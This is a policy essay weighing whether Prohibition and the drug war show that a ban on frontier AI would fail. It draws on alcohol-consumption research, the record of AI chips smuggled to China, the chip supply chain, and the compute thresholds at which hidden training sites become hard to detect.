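# Do Prohibition and the drug war show that bans on frontier AI would fail?

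## The argument from Prohibition and the drug war, and what those bans did

Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. A ban would make it a crime to build models beyond a certain level of capability. Some opponents predict that such a ban would create a black market and prove unenforceable, as they say happened with the war on drugs and with Prohibition, the US ban on making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. Advocates answer that a frontier model is much harder to make in secret than liquor.

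In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced such a ban in the US Congress. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any AI able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system, and would halt work on other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process running. An individual who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution. In the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors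 also commit the US to seeking international agreements to prevent anyone from building superintelligence elsewhere. When the bill was launched, it was unclear how many votes it could attract, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

A bill in the UK has the same aim, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that Britain should go first by prohibiting the development of superintelligence on its own soil, and then assemble a coalition of states for a global prohibition.

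Developers make a model by training it. During training, chips process enormous quantities of data and adjust the model's parameters, or weights, a little at a time until its outputs improve. Compute is the computing power this takes, and engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A frontier run occupies many thousands of AI chips, which are specialized data-center processors such as Nvidia's H100, for weeks or months. Nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, so inspectors would probably have to look for the chips to stop a forbidden project in time.

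### The argument and the people who make it

The argument from Prohibition has four premises:

1. People go on wanting a product after the state bans it.
2. Illegal suppliers meet the demand.
3. The illegal product is worse than the legal one.
4. Enforcement does harm of its own.

Applied to AI, the argument is that a ban would shift dangerous systems to less careful people and make the public pay for enforcement.

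The theory behind this argument predates the AI debate. *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that prohibition of "mutually beneficial exchanges is doomed to failure", and extends the lesson to drugs, tobacco, gambling and insider trading. AI is not on that list, though a theory this general would cover it. *Can tax policy help us control artificial intelligence* (2025), published in Marquette University's Marquette Today, does connect Prohibition to AI. It presents Prohibition as the classic case of command-and-control regulation going wrong, and taxation as the more efficient way to reach a social goal.

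Other critics predict a black market in AI on more general grounds. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, which includes the heading "If it is outlawed, only outlaws will have it", forecasts that research would move to China, that North Korea or Iran might pursue it covertly, and that criminals might build black-market versions from leaked code. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports a similar warning from a coalition of tech leaders and scholars, who expect a ban to drive research underground or toward less trustworthy states. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more sympathetic to the sponsors. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but objects to a permanent, unilateral ban.

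The economist John Cochrane thinks governments should not regulate AI until they have experience of what it does and what costs it imposes, according to Sooran's summary in *Cochrane's Law*. That objection would apply even if a ban were perfectly enforceable, so the history of bootlegging is not evidence for or against it.

The bill also has a drafting problem, which Del Schlangen raised in November 2026 in Reason, a libertarian magazine. Its text is broader than the sponsors' summary. It bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. But the sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw AI that frontier labs develop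 now.

The narrower a ban on AI, the less it resembles the Volstead Act, the 1919 law that Congress passed to enforce Prohibition. A ban on systems that nobody has built would take nothing away from anyone. A ban on possessing models already in use would, like Prohibition, begin with a large population of existing customers. If it covered open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run, copies of the banned models would also already be in private hands.

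Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, also compares AI regulation to Prohibition, but his argument is about who profits from restriction, not about black markets. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*, reports that he divides the old anti-alcohol coalition into "Baptists", who sincerely thought drink was ruining the country, and "Bootleggers", who stood to get rich once it was illegal. He says the bootleggers of AI are big companies that want "a government-protected cartel", with compliance costs that shut out startups and open-source developers. His argument depends on the restriction working, because a cartel whose rivals can ignore the rules is not worth lobbying for. It also fits licensing better than an outright ban, which would close the big companies' own frontier projects too.

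### What Prohibition did to drinking

Illegal alcohol sales weren't recorded, so economists estimate how much Americans drank in the 1920s from the harm drinking caused. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, used statistics on mortality, mental health and crime. Indicators of this kind include deaths from alcoholism and from cirrhosis (liver scarring caused by heavy drinking), hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. These tend to rise and fall with consumption in years that have sales records, so economists can use them to make a rough estimate of consumption during Prohibition.

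Miron and Zwiebel found that alcohol consumption fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to 60 or 70 percent over the next several years. It changed little immediately after repeal and only later returned to about its pre-Prohibition level. On these numbers, the black market grew large enough to replace roughly half of the consumption the ban had removed, but total consumption stayed about a third below its earlier level for as long as the law stood.

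It is unclear how much of the drop the law caused. Several earlier authors credited Prohibition with cutting cirrhosis deaths by almost half, typically by comparing a year such as 1915 with one such as 1925. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, looked at the years in between. They found that the death rate began to fall in 1908, fell faster from about 1916, and had almost reached its 1920 low by 1919. The constitutional ban took effect in January 1920, so it cannot have caused most of that decline.

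State laws do not explain the early decline either. Thirty-one states had gone dry by 1918, but they were mostly rural, and 52 percent of Americans still lived in wet states. Many of the dry laws also allowed some alcohol. An Alabaman, for example, could lawfully import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days. Dills and Miron compared death rates across states and years and estimated that constitutional Prohibition cut cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20 percent. Cirrhosis is an imperfect measure of drinking because it takes years to develop, and when they tested data from sixteen countries, they found a real but noisy link between the two.

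An essay against drug prohibition that the history magazine American Heritage ran in the early 1990s also dates the steepest fall in American drinking to 1916–1922, and credits temperance campaigning, wartime grain conservation and hostility to German beer. It compares the United States with Britain, which never banned alcohol but restricted supply during the First World War, raised taxes and cut the hours of sale. Britain's cirrhosis death rate fell from 10 per 100,000 in 1914 to 5 in 1920 and 2 in the 1940s. The American rate fell from as high as 15 to 7 and then rose again.

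Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, is more sceptical still. He finds that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He offers three possible reasons: drinkers may not care much about price, the ban may have made alcohol more attractive as forbidden fruit, or prices may not have risen much because black-market suppliers could evade regulations and taxes cheaply. Miron sees some support in the data for the last possibility, but it fits poorly with the prices that the economist Irving Fisher collected at the time and the Cato Institute reproduces, which show beer up more than 700 percent and spirits up 270 percent. Whether or not prices rose much, suppliers entered the black market. But if Prohibition failed because evasion was cheap, a ban on something expensive to make in secret should work better.

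The premises about a worse product and harmful enforcement have solid support for alcohol, although the timing of the rise in homicide complicates the evidence. The Cato Institute cites a count of deaths from poisoned liquor that rose from 1,064 in 1920 to 4,154 in 1925. The Bureau of Prohibition's annual budget tripled during the decade, and the number of federal convicts rose from 4,000 before the alcohol and narcotics bans to 26,589 in 1932. Cato also blames Prohibition for a 78 percent rise in big-city homicide, from 5.6 per 100,000 in the first decade of the century to 10 in the 1920s. But the rate was already 8.4 in the 1910s, so most of the increase came before 1920. Cato attributes the earlier rise to state prohibitions, wartime restrictions and the 1914 narcotics law. Still, critics who refuse to credit national Prohibition with a fall in cirrhosis that came before it should be equally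 careful about blaming it for the rise in homicide.

The repeal of Prohibition is weaker evidence that the ban was unenforceable than it seems, because voters can abandon a ban that is partly working. *Alcohol as cultural asset*, a historical study in German, argues that Prohibition ended because the Depression made a tax on legal alcohol attractive, not because of the illegal trade. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* cites a commission that found that problem drinking was lower in the early years, but that the public still felt the law was an intolerable loss of freedom.

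### Drugs and the iron law of prohibition

The record of drug bans on price, availability and potency is mixed. Enforcement can make a particular drug scarce. According to American Heritage, US efforts in the 1980s significantly reduced the supply of marijuana and raised its price, and anti-opium laws after the Second World War effectively suppressed opium in several Asian countries where its use was traditional. Substitution followed, as marijuana dealers and users had a reason to move to cocaine and the Asian countries acquired heroin industries. During the 1980s, while the US was spending heavily on enforcement, the retail purity of heroin and cocaine rose and cheap, highly potent crack reached American cities, whereas real pressure on supply should have made drugs weaker and more expensive.

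Critics of drug laws call this pattern, in which more intense enforcement makes the banned substance more potent, the iron law of prohibition. The Cato Institute credits the phrase to Richard Cowan. An illegal seller's largest cost is avoiding detection, and bulkier goods are easier to detect. A truckload of whiskey holds many times more alcohol than a truckload of beer and is no easier to spot. So the price of beer rose much faster than the price of spirits, and Americans, who had spent about equally on the two before 1920, switched almost entirely to spirits and fortified wine.

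The law describes an incentive, and the size of its effect varies. It applies when a seller can fit the same dose into a smaller package. In AI, the bulky, conspicuous part is the compute, so the equivalent of switching from beer to whiskey would be switching to algorithms that reach the same capability with fewer chips. Bootleggers could not sell anything stronger than pure alcohol, but nobody knows where the corresponding limit lies for algorithms.

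Addiction figures complicate the case against drug laws. By American Heritage's own account, the share of Americans addicted to opiates was two or three times higher in the late nineteenth century, when there were almost no controls, than in the early 1990s. The essay attributes the decline to better medicine and to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which reduced sales of patent medicines containing opiates and cocaine by making manufacturers list those drugs on the label. That may be right, but it doesn't show what effect the bans themselves had.

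Opiates are also supplied legally. A hospital patient on morphine gets a known dose from a licensed manufacturer, while a heroin user gets a powder of unknown strength, perhaps cut with something poisonous. Licensing does not prevent all misuse. Under Prohibition, liquor sales by physicians and hospitals doubled between 1923 and 1931 despite strict new rules, an increase that illness does not explain. But a licensed firm is far easier to police than a dealer because it has an address, keeps records and has a business to lose. Frontier AI developers are more like drug companies than moonshiners in this respect, since they are few, large and well known.

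The Sanders–Casar bill would create both situations. Advanced AI would eventually get a legal channel, with a regulator reviewing models, but superintelligence, like heroin, would have none, so anyone who still wanted it would have to break the law.

### When one violation is enough

Failure also means something different for a ban on superintelligence than for a ban on alcohol. The harm from alcohol is roughly a sum over drinkers, so a ban that cuts drinking by a third cuts the harm by about a third, or more if the heaviest drinkers cut back. Each speakeasy that survives adds only a little harm. The harm that advocates of an AI ban fear depends on the largest violation. If building a superintelligence takes some minimum amount of compute, a single project above that minimum defeats the ban completely, while a thousand hobbyists who each train a model with a thousandth of that compute do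 none of the harm the ban is meant to prevent, as long as they cannot pool their chips.

This both helps and hurts the advocates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups each have a 1 percent chance per year of finishing a forbidden project undetected. For police enforcing a ban on alcohol, that would be an excellent result. But over ten years, if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one group succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. On the other hand, enforcers can ignore nearly everybody because they need to find only projects big enough to matter, whereas Prohibition agents also had to worry about people making liquor at home.

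Critics of the unenforceability argument often reply that no law is fully enforceable. In *Every law is unenforceable*, Kotsko makes this point about a law school's ban on student use of AI, noting that people commit murder and drive drunk every day, yet nobody proposes to legalize either. That reply is enough for most laws but not for a ban on superintelligence, because a state can tolerate some undetected drunk drivers, while the ban's advocates believe the world cannot tolerate even one undetected superintelligence.

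The advocates accept this standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put it in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026) called the book an extreme proposal to outlaw promising progress. In the book's online supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* says that signatory states may have to use military force against a country determined to press ahead. Another page, *Why a research ban*, concedes that if people could ever train powerful AI on consumer hardware, the measures against it "would need to become onerous, and would fail more quickly". Banning AI would then be much more like banning alcohol.

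A ban that eventually fails may still delay a technology. The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition* reports a search for every large-scale ban on a technology in the past thousand years, which found about 40. It concludes that prohibitions are "in effect postponements", which have become shorter as technology speeds up. The chart behind this conclusion includes only bans that have ended, so a recent ban can appear only if it was brief, and this accounts for some of the apparent shortening. Even if the conclusion is right, it counts only against a permanent ban, because supporters of a pause are asking for a postponement.

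Prohibition and the drug war show that outlawing a trade is not always enough to end it, but two failures don't establish that bans fail in general. The two cases also aren't independent tests, because the US adopted both bans within a few years of each other and both covered goods that millions of people wanted for themselves and that small producers could make from cheap ingredients. A critic who applies the result to AI has to show that the same causes would make an AI ban fail.

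Some features of Prohibition and the drug war would plausibly recur under a ban on frontier AI. Companies and governments would still want the technology, perhaps more than people want alcohol, and a secret laboratory would probably take fewer precautions than a public one. The mass black market would be harder to reproduce. A bootlegger could live off a few dozen discreet customers, but a company that had spent billions on an illegal model would need to sell it so widely that the police would hear of it. A government can pay for a model itself and never sell it, so a hostile state is a more serious worry for an AI ban than organized crime.

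The analogy is weakest on supply. A moonshiner could buy the sugar, yeast and still he needed without anyone asking why. An outlaw AI developer would need thousands of chips from a few manufacturers, and would have to get them without the seller, the shipper or the power company revealing the project.

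## Can AI chips be controlled? The supply chain and the smuggling record

Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for an enforceable ban on that dependence. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that governments could find and monitor every facility that matters, with little effect on consumer hardware. It offers its proposals as first drafts for experts to improve. The campaign group PauseAI makes the same argument in *The Feasibility of a Pause* and says governments could track AI chips as they track the materials for nuclear weapons.

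Researchers in compute governance (regulating AI through its hardware) usually give four reasons for starting with chips. Chips are detectable, since large numbers of them fill buildings and draw a lot of power. They are excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply someone. They are quantifiable, so a law can set a numerical limit. And their supply chain is concentrated. Alcohol is quantifiable too (the Volstead Act set its limit at 0.5 percent), but moonshining lacks the other three properties.

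### From the lithography machine to the data center

Lithography machines use light to project a chip's circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that produce it. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Zeiss, in Germany, makes the optics, and PauseAI doubts in *Building the Pause Button* that any other company could. The Dutch government already requires export permits for the machines. They also have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan. Inspectors could use ASML's sales records to find and visit every machine. By contrast, a still can be made from a pot and some copper pipe, and a cannabis grower needs only one seed to start because the crop produces more.

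Factories called fabs use these machines to make the chips. PauseAI's two pages disagree slightly about how many companies can make the most advanced ones. One says only the Taiwanese company TSMC can. The other gives TSMC about 90 percent of modern AI chips, names Samsung as a second capable producer, and says China's SMIC is catching up with older machines, though many of its chips are faulty. If the second page is right, a worldwide ban would need inspectors in Chinese fabs as well as Taiwanese ones. The inspectors would also have to check what each fab was making, because some of the same infrastructure produces phone chips. But there are few fabs to inspect, and building one is far harder than making alcohol, which people can do by fermenting sugar with yeast in a bucket. A modern fab costs $10 billion to $20 billion, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even a technologically advanced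 country would need more than a decade to replicate the whole supply chain.

Packaging companies then mount the finished processor and connect it to its memory. The US government already regulates this step. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), fabs and packagers must presume that advanced chips from a designer not on an approved list are controlled data-center products unless they can show otherwise. A November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to do so.

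AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate production. This memory may be the hardest part of the supply chain for China to work around. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory the figure could be around 1 percent by 2028.

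The chips end up in data centers, and Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. One AI chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much power as a small city, and satellites can detect the buildings, power lines and waste heat. A government could put its data center inside a mountain and generate power there, but it would need a lot of fuel. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that 10,000 advanced chips running on diesel would need about one tank truck of fuel every day, and 200,000 chips would need about twenty. Police also use electricity use and heat to look for indoor cannabis farms, but a grower can fit a farm in a closet and still produce enough to sell.

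A ban can fail even when the main producers are large and visible. The American alcohol industry had many such producers in 1919, and the government knew where the breweries were, but Prohibition failed to stop drinking because thousands of small producers and importers replaced them. The best point made by advocates of an AI ban is that no small producer can replace TSMC.

### What MIRI's draft agreement would do with the chips

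Control over factories only affects new chips, and many already exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to locate existing AI chips, consolidate them in monitored facilities, track every new one, and check how owners use them. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads.

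Intelligence agencies and police would search for the chips using sales records, mandatory reporting, power data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Members would also restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Existing AI services could continue, so inspectors would have to distinguish data centers running old models from those training new ones.

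Checking how chips are used is harder than counting them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that inspectors would need physical access to today's chips, and that remote checks might suffice only if manufacturers designed new chips for the purpose. In its list of verification methods, PauseAI acknowledges that owners may disable or spoof location tracking, that modified firmware can defeat reporting built into the chip, and that satellites have trouble detecting underground sites. These weaknesses don't defeat the plan, since an evader would have to beat several methods at once, but they make it depend on inspectors being allowed into the sites. Scher and colleagues concede that bans "are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies", and they expect monitoring to get harder as chips spread and bottlenecks in the supply chain loosen.

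### Are AI chips like Xanax?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares chip control to a different kind of drug law. His July 2026 essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal that the United States and China track AI chips and let capabilities rise slowly. Chip factories, their customers and data centers would register with the government and submit to inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips.

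Alexander points out that the US already regulates potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall in much this way. Cocaine bans led to no-knock raids and drug cartels, while the rules for Xanax led to paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. Yet a month's supply of Xanax costs $14, and most people never notice the system. Alexander argues that AI chip factories should be easier to regulate than Xanax factories because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them. Regulation might raise chip prices by a few percent.

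This is a good answer to the claim that chip control requires a police state, but a weaker one to the claim that chips would leak, because controlled medicines leak too. Patients sell or give away pills, and during the US opioid epidemic some clinics prescribed to almost anyone who paid, even though the manufacturers and pharmacies were registered. Legal medical liquor also became a way around Prohibition.

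AI chips should be harder to divert than pills in one respect. Medicines are diverted mostly at the retail end, where millions of patients take them home, whereas an AI chip goes to a data center and can stay there under inspection. But a diverted chip works for years, while a pill can be used only once, so even a small amount of diversion each year builds up into a stockpile. The comparison also assumes that one government, or several cooperating governments, controls the whole route from factory to user. US export controls on AI chips are a test of what happens without that control.

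### How many chips reached China

Since October 2022 the US has required licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's, or roughly what xAI, a leading American lab, had at the time.

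Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total separately from export and resale evidence. For the export estimate, it compiled indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly went missing or left lawful channels. It lowered that figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. For the resale estimate, it multiplied the number of black-market vendors on the Chinese side by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an amount for buyers who arranged their own imports. Epoch AI simulated both estimates many times with different assumptions, which gave medians of 530,000 for exports and 700,000 for resale, and combined the results.

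Epoch AI's estimate depends most on the share of smuggling it assumes is detected. Its central guess is a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It thinks those are better comparisons than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can reconstruct earlier shipments from the records. A detection rate of 10 percent would imply eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 percent, and there isn't enough evidence to tell which is closer to the true rate.

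Epoch AI says the documented cases are "neither a ceiling nor a floor", because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may not have reached China. It is still almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, though this is slightly inconsistent with a 90 percent interval that starts at 290,000. Two suspected schemes account for nearly nine-tenths of the documented total, so that figure would fall sharply if the allegations about either proved mostly wrong.

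Other estimates are similar but not independent of one another. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI used the think tank's method for its resale estimate.

The larger of the two schemes involves servers from the American company Super Micro. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two others with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) treats the case as a failure of the industry to police itself. Prosecutors say $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI reads the indictment as stating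 outright that $510 million worth reached China and implying that at least half of the total did. Liaw pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026), and the indictment did not name Super Micro.

The other scheme concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that allegedly imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than its data centers appeared to contain. ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) describes the company as central to the current claims about Nvidia and reports that it is conducting an internal investigation.

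Later cases have involved the chip supplier. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation* (Revell, Kazin and Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November during an internal investigation into his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. These are allegations, but they point to a drawback of a concentrated supply chain. Inspectors have fewer companies to watch, but one corrupt insider can divert a large number of chips.

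Customs records offer a check on smuggling that does not depend on anyone getting caught. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 analysis by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how the two customs services classify goods or record their origin. Some of these servers may also belong to schemes already in Epoch AI's database, so the $3 billion should not be added to the other figures.

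### Renting chips, and what the controls achieved

Chinese labs could use chips without smuggling them by renting time on chips in other countries. US rules generally allowed this, and Epoch AI's estimate leaves it out. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the practice with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center that supplies significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which works out to about 760 H100s, and linked data centers count together. Those already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a license.

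The same rule requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but it exempts American companies. It came four years after the original controls.

Even with these gaps, the controls seem to have kept China short of compute. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, against 72 percent in the US. Moonshot, one of China's leading labs, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented foreign chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). The controls are not the only cause of the shortage, since the Chinese government itself restricted imports of the H20, a weaker chip that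 Nvidia designed to comply with US rules.

The chip embargo has set back Chinese models less than Chinese hardware. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, cites an Epoch AI comparison that put Chinese models about seven months behind the leading American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) puts the best Chinese open-weight model only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If a large disadvantage in compute sets a lab back only months, a leaky chip embargo is a poor way to stop anyone permanently. A worldwide ban might do better, because Chinese labs can currently learn from the methods and outputs of American models, and under a ban there would be no legal frontier models to copy.

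### Does the smuggling record count against a ban?

Critics can fairly say that a black market formed fast. By July 2024, less than two years after the first broad controls, Wall Street Journal reporters had found more than 70 distributors of banned chips in China. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* cites the Financial Times' count that smugglers sold $1 billion of Nvidia chips in the three months after the US also restricted the H20 in April 2025. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* concludes that buyers are systematically circumventing the controls. All of this happened even though the chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and come from very few factories.

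Advocates of a ban reply that export controls are a different kind of law. The Chinese government did not enforce them, and selling the chips is legal inside China, so smugglers had to fool the authorities only until the goods crossed the border. After that, dealers could advertise. The smugglers were like bootleggers carrying whiskey from a dry country into a wet one. This reply is convincing only for a ban that China enforces at home.

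They can also point out that smuggling was harder to detect alongside an enormous legal trade. China legally imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, and in December 2025 the US announced that it would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Data centers across Southeast Asia could legally buy the best chips. If every new chip had a registered owner and a known location, a missing shipment would be much easier to notice. But the MIRI draft would keep existing AI services running, so some legal trade would remain for smugglers to exploit.

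The best-supported reply is that enforcement was thin. Malaysia began requiring permits to ship American AI chips only in 2025, under US pressure, and in October 2026 it intercepted $12.2 million of servers, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That is less than half a percent of the value of the alleged Super Micro scheme. In July 2026, C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) still called for stronger, consistently enforced checks on resellers and distributors. Governments could plainly do more. But supporters of Prohibition also blamed weak enforcement, and advocates of an AI ban would have to show that governments would fund better enforcement.

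Because a single violation could defeat a ban on superintelligence, the size of each diversion matters more than the smuggled chips' 3 percent share of the world's compute. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that training a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips. The alleged Super Micro diversion amounts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed's missing chips amount to about 111,000. Either might have supplied a banned frontier project if one buyer had collected all the chips. The available evidence suggests that brokers spread them among many customers, but a government could buy them up and bring them together in one place.

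Investigators eventually noticed both suspected schemes, which supports the advocates' case. But detecting a diversion is easier than intercepting it, and by the time of the Super Micro indictment, many of the servers had allegedly been in China for months. Late detection would be good enough if police could seize the chips before a training run finished, but American police can't do that in China.

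Governments have much more control over companies that operate openly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI lab Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Alexander writes that officials feared hacking and terrorism, and that Anthropic had to promise additional safeguards for Claude Fable before its return. So a government can take a leading model off the market quickly, without new legislation, if the developer is willing to comply. In this case, Anthropic had already trained the models, and officials did not have to find hidden chips.

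## How small could a forbidden AI project be?

Chip controls can stop a forbidden project only while it needs more chips than someone can hide. The number of chips needed to reach a given capability is falling because researchers keep finding ways to use less compute. A ban that inspectors can enforce today may therefore be unenforceable in a few years, even if every government still supports it.

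In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) look for the point at which enforcement breaks down. They divide enforcement into three problems for inspectors: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure every new chip goes into a monitored facility, and finding existing chips outside the system.

As the compute needed for a violation shrinks, a violation could happen at more facilities, so monitoring known chips gets more expensive. It still works, because inspectors check chips one by one and can cut a facility's power if they can't tell what it is doing. Tracking new chips also keeps working as long as so few companies can make them. Finding hidden chips fails first, because inspectors recognize a data center mainly by its size.

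A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and needs far more cooling equipment than an ordinary building its size, so satellites can usually spot it. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because many more data centers draw similar amounts of power. Between 335 and 1,325 known data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

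Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners made no effort to hide them. If the owners tried to hide them, sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. In *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), their short summary of the paper, they say a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That rule of thumb is too optimistic, since anyone building a forbidden data center would presumably try to hide it.

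The 10,000 figure is also uncertain because, as the paper acknowledges, it rests on a single open-source analysis in which a program classified satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four misses don't establish a lower limit on the size that can be detected, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

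If governments track all new production, the hidden stock of chips can't grow, so finding it is a one-time job, though still a big one. Researchers can trace about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave around a million unaccounted for. The search would have to include chips already smuggled into China.

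### What the draft limits mean in chips

Proposed caps on the size of AI training runs differ by as much as a factor of a thousand. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests an initial ceiling of 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both prohibit runs above 10²⁷ and require licenses for those above 10²⁵.

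To see what these limits mean in practice, assume that each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 percent of its theoretical maximum. Ten thousand of them running for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 30 times MIRI's limit and three times the 10²⁵ limit, but only 3 percent of 10²⁷. The time needed to reach each limit depends on the number of chips:

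| H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Breaking the 10²⁷ limit within a year would take nearly 100,000 chips, about as many as the largest site that might stay hidden would hold. Breaking the 10²⁵ limit in ten months would take 1,000 chips, a tenth of the number that satellites can reliably find. For the 10²⁴ limit, 100 chips are enough, so searching for large buildings can't enforce it.

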